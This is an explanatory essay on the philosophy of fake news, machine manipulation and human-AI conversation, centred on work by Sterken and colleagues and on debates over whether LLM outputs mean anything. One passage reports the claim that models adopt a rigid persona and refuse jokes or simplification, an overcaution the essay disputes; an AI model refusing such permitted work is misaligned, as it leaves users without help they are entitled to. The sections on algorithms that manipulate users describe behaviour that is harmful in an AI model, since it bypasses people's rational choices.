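Their test case is Pizzagate. On 30 October 2016 a white supremacist posing on Twitter as a Jewish lawyer claimed that New York police had found emails about a paedophile ring. Prominent Democrats were supposedly running it from a pizza restaurant in Washington. The story spread through social media and right-wing websites and eventually reached mainstream media in Turkey.

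Suppose the man sincerely believed that Hillary Clinton's emails used "cheese pizza" as code for child pornography. His story would then not be fake news under the philosopher Regina Rini's definition, which requires a story's creators to know that it is substantially false and to want to deceive people. Pepp and colleagues would still count it as fake news, because it spread widely as news without the checks that journalism requires. Their view seems better, because the man's sincerity would have made no difference to the readers who passed the story on.

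Their definition also has stranger consequences. If a conscientious journalist investigated a false story, found only bad sources that happened to confirm it, and published it, the story would stop being fake news, although it would be no more accurate. The three count this as an advantage, because it distinguishes an honest failure of journalism from a story that never went through journalism. They also accept that true reports could be fake news if a reliable algorithm produced them and people treated them as journalism. They argue that good journalism shows readers why they should believe a story, and the algorithm would not. The distinction is reasonable, but many people would hesitate to call an accurate report fake.

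Pepp and colleagues think recent fake news is new in how it spreads. Newspapers once needed presses and delivery vans, but social media users can now distribute stories by sharing them. They regard sharing as a new kind of speech act that resembles pointing at something. A person who shares an article because she likes the photograph has not asserted that the article is true, and she is not being insincere if she doubts it. They conjecture that this makes sharing seem low in risk and so helps fake news spread. The role of sharing also leads them to ask how much responsibility social media companies should bear, since these companies have in effect become the publishers.

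Rini notes that people tend to roll their eyes at the disclaimer "a retweet is not an endorsement", which suggests that sharing conveys some approval. Pepp and colleagues call this a fair criticism but answer that people also share embarrassing selfies to mock them, so sharing does not in itself convey approval.

In *Online Communication* (2021), Michaelson, Pepp and Sterken discuss amplification, another speech act that has become prominent online. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, amplification raises puzzles for the strategy of fighting speech with more speech. For example, someone who reposts a false story to rebut it also shows it to her own followers.

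### Whether to keep the term

Joshua Habgood-Coote argues in *Stop Talking about Fake News!* (2019) that academics and journalists should give up the term. He repeats his three reasons in *Fake news, conceptual engineering, and linguistic resistance* (2022): "fake news" has no stable public meaning, nobody needs it, and it is a vehicle for propaganda. A politician can use it to dismiss an accurate report, for instance. Habgood-Coote advises against using the term but does not propose a ban, since he claims no right to legislate how people talk.

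In *Why We Should Keep Talking about Fake News*, Pepp, Michaelson and Sterken (2019) reply that these reasons do not justify abandoning the term, so people may go on using it unless someone finds better reasons. Their argument does not show that the term is indispensable, and in their other paper they leave open whether their project needs it.

The dispute is itself about a linguistic intervention, since Habgood-Coote wants people to stop using the term "fake news", while Pepp, Michaelson and Sterken offer a definition meant partly to improve on existing usage. Their definition would give the term a steadier meaning if people adopted it, but politicians who use it to discredit reporters have little reason to do so. Dropping the term would not stop those politicians either, although it would remove any respectability that academic use gives the term.

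### Manipulation without intentions

One reason for leaving intentions out of the definition of fake news is that machines can produce it. A program that learns to maximise views might start generating false news stories even if none of its programmers intended to deceive anyone. Manipulation raises a similar problem. If manipulating people requires intending to manipulate them, an advertising algorithm without intentions cannot do it, however it affects their choices.

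In *Manipulative Machines* (2022), Pepp, Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Michaelson look for a way to think about manipulation that could apply to anything from Facebook's advertising algorithm to a superintelligent AI. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, a conservative view makes small changes to existing theories, which define manipulation by the kind of influence involved. A system without intentions could then be literally manipulative if it had the right kind of influence. On a dismissive view, it doesn't matter much whether machines are literally manipulative, as long as people can classify them that way. A regulator with this view could restrict a harmful algorithm without first deciding whether it has intentions.

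In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a popular version of the chapter, the four are optimistic about a theory of manipulation that doesn't require intentions. On the simplest such theory, manipulation is influence that bypasses someone's rational decision-making. To show that this is too broad, they describe a man called Daniel. Another person's influence suddenly fills him with a desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. The desire bypasses his rational decision-making, but the other person has not manipulated him.

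They therefore want to revise the theory so that it covers manipulative algorithms and excludes Daniel's case. If no revision works, they say, people may have to admit that they don't really know what they mean when they call machines manipulative. It is hard to separate the two cases without bringing intentions back in. One difference is that an algorithm may influence people this way regularly, because this serves the goal its designers set, whereas the effect on Daniel could be a one-off accident. The choice of theory matters most for simple systems such as advertising algorithms. A superintelligent AI might have intentions, and could then count as manipulative even on a theory that requires intentions.

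## What it takes for AI systems to converse as people do

In June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT, Sterken gave a talk in Oslo with Eliot Michaelson and Jessica Pepp called "The Alignment Problem in Human-AI Communication". It opened a two-day workshop, according to PhilEvents' *Communicating with AI* (2022). Sterken returned to the subject three years later with James Ravi Kirkpatrick, a philosopher at Oxford.

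In *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context*, Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025) ask whether large language models follow the norms of human conversation. Developers commonly train these models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but a model could be all three and still converse badly, for example by giving a long, accurate answer to someone who was joking. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, had already discussed which conversational norms such systems should follow. Sterken and Kirkpatrick concentrate on how a system handles context and shared information.

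They are concerned that misunderstandings could do harm in medicine, law or emergencies, and that people who talk to machines a lot may come to talk differently to each other. They think conversation is already shifting towards one-sided prompting, but offer no data.

### What speakers keep track of

Suppose two friends agree that it will be sunny today but have not agreed whether it will be warm enough for the beach. The claim that it will be sunny is then part of their common ground. On the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account, a friend who asserts that it will be warm enough is proposing to add this to the common ground. If the other accepts, both can take it for granted from then on.

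Speakers rely on common ground to interpret each other. "We should go there" makes no sense as an opening remark, but if someone has just praised a restaurant called Lao Ma Spicy, "there" refers to the restaurant. People can also share less common ground than they realise. If John believes that Jones murdered Smith, and Mary believes that Brown did, they can discuss "the murderer of Smith" for some time while John forms beliefs about Jones and Mary forms beliefs about Brown.

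David Lewis compared conversation to a baseball game with a scoreboard. The conversational scoreboard records the moves people have made and whatever determines which moves they can make next, such as who "he" could refer to and how precise everyone has to be. In one of the paper's examples, Alice says she saw John at the library, and Bob answers that studying won't help John with tomorrow's exam. Bob has added the assumption that John was there to study. Alice removes it by explaining that John was reading a novel.

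Conversations also have questions under discussion, which determine what counts as relevant. If the question is where to eat, "My knee is hurting" works as a request for somewhere close, but "Route 20 is the longest road in the US" has no obvious relevance.

All this becomes harder under context collapse, in which audiences or situations with different norms merge into one. The civil rights activist Stokely Carmichael spoke differently to Black and white audiences until radio and television carried his speeches to both. He then had to choose, and he kept the style he used with Black audiences. Ordinary social media users face the same difficulty and can hardly tell what is common ground. The philosopher Karen Lewis, whom Sterken and Kirkpatrick quote, compares posting online to shouting into a crowded auditorium without knowing who will hear.

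Philosophers disagree about much of this, and some don't appeal to conversational norms at all. Sterken and Kirkpatrick acknowledge the disagreement but think their main conclusions would hold on other theories too.

### The CONTEXT-ALIGN criteria

From these theories they derive eleven criteria for a good conversational system, which they call CONTEXT-ALIGN. The criteria make four kinds of demand:

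- The system should keep up with the conversation. It has to work out what "there" or "tall" means on each occasion and update the common ground, the scoreboard and the question under discussion.
- It should understand and use indirect speech, such as hints and sarcasm, and its ethical principles should not do disproportionate damage to communication.
- It should notice when something has gone wrong, ask about the intended audience, accept corrections, and show users on request how it understands the situation.
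- It should carry over information from earlier conversations, within the limits of privacy.

The criteria build on existing tests of skills such as interpreting figurative language. They are not yet a test themselves, because they don't set a level that a system has to reach. Two of them are also in tension, since a system should keep the common ground of different conversations separate but also use what it learned in earlier ones. People use judgement to do both, as when a doctor who meets a patient at a party remembers the patient's illness but doesn't mention it.

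### Keeping too much context or too little

An LLM can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. At each turn the model receives the new message and as much of the earlier conversation as fits, so in a very long conversation the oldest parts drop out. If the part that names John has dropped out, the model may be unable to tell who a later "he" refers to. A system helping someone repair a computer might recommend one solution and, once that advice has dropped out, another that conflicts with it.

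Developers can reduce the problem by having the system summarise the earlier conversation, though a summary may omit a detail that matters later. They can also use a larger window, which costs more to run, or store facts in a separate memory, but the system then has to find the right ones.

Sterken and Kirkpatrick argue that these remedies create a new problem similar to context collapse. If a customer asks about a software bug and then about a bill, a system that keeps both topics may answer the billing question with troubleshooting steps. A chatbot companion may bring up philosophy in a chat about a holiday because the user once mentioned an interest in it. Developers therefore face a dilemma between keeping so much context that the system blends separate matters and keeping so little that it loses coherence.

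The examples of forgetting have dated quickly. Claude 3, one of the models the paper discusses, could already take in about 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly the length of a long novel. Few conversations would exceed that limit and cause the model to lose John's name, although long projects still can.

The argument about blending is more general but incomplete. People remember a great deal about their friends without mixing up unrelated topics, so a system that keeps information will blend topics only if it also fails to select what is relevant. Sterken and Kirkpatrick think LLMs are prone to this because they handle a conversation as one long string of text, without a structured model of it. But they also explain that LLMs have an attention mechanism, which weighs how relevant the words in a text are to one another, even when they are far apart, and this is a way of selecting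 what is relevant. Experiments would be needed to show how well it works in long conversations, and the paper reports none.

### Prompts that have to supply the context

Sterken and Kirkpatrick regard prompting as a new kind of speech act, because a prompt, the text a user enters, often has to serve as both an utterance and its context. In one example, the user tells the model to assume it is a historian of 18th-century trade routes and to explain the significance of the Silk Road to a high school student in non-technical language. A history teacher asking a colleague for help with a lesson could leave most of this unsaid.

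Much of what people leave unsaid would be hard to spell out. Sterken and Kirkpatrick illustrate John Searle's idea that practical background abilities guide interpretation with the example of someone who hears "cut the cake" and reaches for a knife, not a lawnmower. People also adjust to each other as they talk. Sterken and Kirkpatrick compare the user of an LLM, by contrast, to a theatre director who has to fix the stage, lighting and script before the actor begins.

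The user may provide too little context or conflicting context. Someone who asks for advice about a "work conflict" without naming an industry may get an answer that mixes the norms of companies, universities and gig work. If someone asks for a formal email to their boss but adds "keep it casual" because the two are close friends, the model has to choose between the instructions, and the user may not be able to tell which one it favoured.

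Conversing with an LLM does differ from conversing with a person, but Sterken and Kirkpatrick overstate the contrast. A person who writes to a stranger for advice also has to explain the situation. Sterken and Kirkpatrick claim that LLMs interpret later turns strictly within the frame that the first prompt sets, so a user who moves from climate policy to historical precedents may derail the exchange. But by their own account, the model receives each new turn along with the earlier ones, and nothing in that design stops a later message from changing the frame.

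*Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication* (October 2026) tested whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro could expand abbreviations into full phrases, as a communication aid for people with speech difficulties might. When the model had information about the situation but no earlier conversation, its five best guesses included the intended phrase 88% of the time. This counts against the idea that LLMs cannot use context, but it fits the complaint that somebody has to provide it, since the researchers supplied the information.

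However, that somebody doesn't have to be the user. *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication* (2026) also covers "steering", in which researchers directly adjust a model's internal activity. For context such as the speaker's emotions, steering worked about as well as putting the information in the prompt.

Building up shared context may be harder. People who keep discussing the same things settle on short expressions for them, so that "the shape that looks like a dancer with one leg in the air" might become "the dancer". *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that people form such conventions with people, and LLMs with LLMs, but that people and LLMs do not form them with each other. This is better evidence for Sterken and Kirkpatrick's worry about common ground than the examples they invented. But the paper also describes earlier work in which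 models did form conventions with human listeners, after researchers had trained them to keep their messages short as well as successful. At least some of the difficulty therefore seems to come from how developers train the models.

### One persona for every situation

Sterken and Kirkpatrick argue that LLMs lack people's flexibility in adapting to different situations. A professor, for example, may joke at her own expense over a conference dinner and then give a formal lecture. Developers give a model standing instructions and train it to be helpful, honest and harmless, which Sterken and Kirkpatrick think fixes one rather corporate persona for every situation. The model may refuse to joke with a user, or tell someone who needs advice on office politics to "focus on teamwork". They compare the model to a person on social media who tries to be acceptable to every audience at once.

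Several of their examples do not hold for current models. They write that a user cannot persuade an LLM to be sarcastic without jailbreaking it (using a trick to get round its safeguards). But chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude will normally answer sarcastically if asked. They also tell jokes, and simplify difficult subjects for children, which Sterken and Kirkpatrick suggest Claude might refuse to do for the sake of accuracy.

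Some models even change their answers without being asked to. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) measured how often models chose stereotyped answers when the task stayed the same but the implied audience changed. When the prompt implied an observer unlike the people in question, DeepSeek's rate rose by about 13 percentage points and Grok's by about 12, while Claude Haiku's hardly moved. Presenting the prompt as overheard conversation raised the rate for five of the six models. The steadiest model behaved best in this test, so although some models do adapt to their audience, adapting is not always good.

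*Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) gives almost the opposite diagnosis. It also finds context collapse in conversations with LLMs, but attributes it partly to the many speaker roles an LLM can take on, as well as to the variety of people who may read its output.

One problem is that Sterken and Kirkpatrick conflate manner with values. The professor changes her tone between dinner and lecture, but presumably she is equally honest at both. Training that gives a model fixed values need not give it a fixed tone. Cases in which values conflict are harder. Their example is a doctor who withholds a terminal diagnosis out of compassion. Many doctors and patients would now think that wrong, so it is not obvious that an AI system should learn to do the same.

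The part of the argument that still holds is that users generally cannot talk a model out of its basic norms the way they might persuade a friend. Developers intend this, because a model that gave up its norms when it met a good argument would also give them up when it met a clever bad one.

### Remedies, and whether the limits are permanent

Some of the proposed remedies are modest. Users could ask a system to state their goal and correct the answer if it is wrong. The system could point out that a request for a formal but casual email is contradictory, or check that the user wants examples from Southeast Asia. Other remedies would change the norms. A model might weigh them differently in different situations, let users adjust them ("Be 20% more honest"), or propose exceptions to them. Sterken and Kirkpatrick expect that AI safety experts might object to letting models propose exceptions.

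*A Context Alignment Pre-processor for Enhancing the Coherence of Human-LLM Dialog* (2026) proposes building similar checks into a separate step before the model replies. This step expands on what the user may have meant, weighs older and newer turns of the conversation differently, and checks whether the model and the user are still aligned before deciding how to proceed. But people would soon tire of a partner who confirmed every assumption. A model asked about the user's goal may also give a sensible answer that doesn't accurately describe how it processed the prompt.

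Despite these proposals, Sterken and Kirkpatrick are inclined to think the limits are "insurmountable in principle, though they might not be". Their arguments support a weaker claim, that present methods of building and training LLMs could lead to certain failures. Users can already try several of the remedies by asking a chatbot to check its assumptions. To support the stronger claim, Sterken and Kirkpatrick would need to identify an obstacle that no redesign could remove. The obvious candidate is that LLMs lack genuine intentionality, meaning that nothing in them is really about anything in the world, but they assume this more than they argue for it.

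Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, does offer an argument of the stronger kind. In his view, only people judge whether an LLM's output is correct, and only people answer for the consequences. To make a commitment, a speaker has to belong to a practice whose members can challenge and sanction each other. This is a matter of the speaker's position and not of ability, so a more capable model would be no closer to it, and no test of behaviour could show that a model had got there. (He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position.)

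Even if Fenoglio is right, an LLM might still satisfy most of CONTEXT-ALIGN. A system can keep track of what "there" refers to, notice a contradiction and accept a correction whether or not anyone can hold it to account.

### The book on communicating with AI

Sterken and Herman Cappelen edited *Communicating with AI* (2026), an open-access collection of 16 chapters from Oxford University Press. A bookseller lists the publication date as about 29 September 2026. The book's topics include whether AI systems mean anything by their outputs, whether their languages might be alien to ours, and who is responsible when a chatbot appears to make a promise or an assertion. Speakers from the 2022 workshop wrote or co-wrote five of the chapters. In *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen calls the book the first major volume of philosophy on how humans can communicate with an AI.

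None of the 16 chapters is by Sterken, although she had written or planned one. The University of Hong Kong's repository has a record, dated 1 July 2024, of her chapter *Communicative Alignment and Representational Safety* for this book, and the AI&Humanity-Lab also lists it. The record includes neither the text nor a reason for the omission. Some of the material may have gone into the 2025 paper with Kirkpatrick, but this is a guess based on the chapter's title.

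Two of the chapters present opposing views on whether LLMs produce meaningful language. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words need a speaker's intentions to have a literal meaning, and that LLMs lack the right kind of intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is a woman called Sita who says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Suppose she believes it is an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to mean that. They think most people would still judge that she said something false. If so, her intention helped determine what "bat" meant, even though her hearers had a more natural interpretation. An LLM that produced the same sentence would have no intention that could help determine what "bat" meant.

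Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to words that are not ambiguous in this way. Any string of letters could have meant something else, and conventions differ between communities. "There is something in the boot" could be about footwear in Canada and a car in Britain, so the speaker's intention has to settle which conventions apply. But there are limits to what intention can settle. A speaker in Toronto cannot mean the car if she has no reason to expect her audience to understand. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can still learn true things from LLMs, but deny that the outputs literally mean anything.

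Cappelen and Josh Dever approach the question through externalism, the view that what words mean depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as how a community has used them. In *Making AI Intelligible*, they use externalism to explain how people and AI systems could share concepts, and argue that existing theories of meaning are too centred on humans. Their chapter in the new book is called "A Hyper-Externalist Manifesto for LLMs". In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they go further and argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent.

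An externalist can point out that people refer to Aristotle without having met him, because they defer to others who use the name, and suggest that LLMs might do the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that deference passes on an intention rather than replacing it. If Sita overhears the remark about the bat and repeats it without knowing which kind was meant, the original speaker's intention determines what she has reported. They also think such cases are rare.

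The reply is weaker if deference does not require a special attitude. Ostertag (2025) explains that some philosophers hope to show that language models can have the intentions deference needs, while others deny that reference depends on deferring to the community. If either group is right, he writes, nothing should prevent a model's words from referring to things.

In their paper, Sterken and Kirkpatrick take neither side. They deny that LLMs have genuine intentionality, which would fit Hattiangadi and Schoubye's position, but they also attribute "alien semantic contents" to LLMs, which suggests that the outputs have content of some kind. Sterken's theory of generics raises the same problem, because it makes the meaning of "Dobermans have floppy ears" depend partly on what the speaker intends. If a chatbot has no intentions, then on her theory something else must determine which generalisation,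 if any, its sentence expresses.
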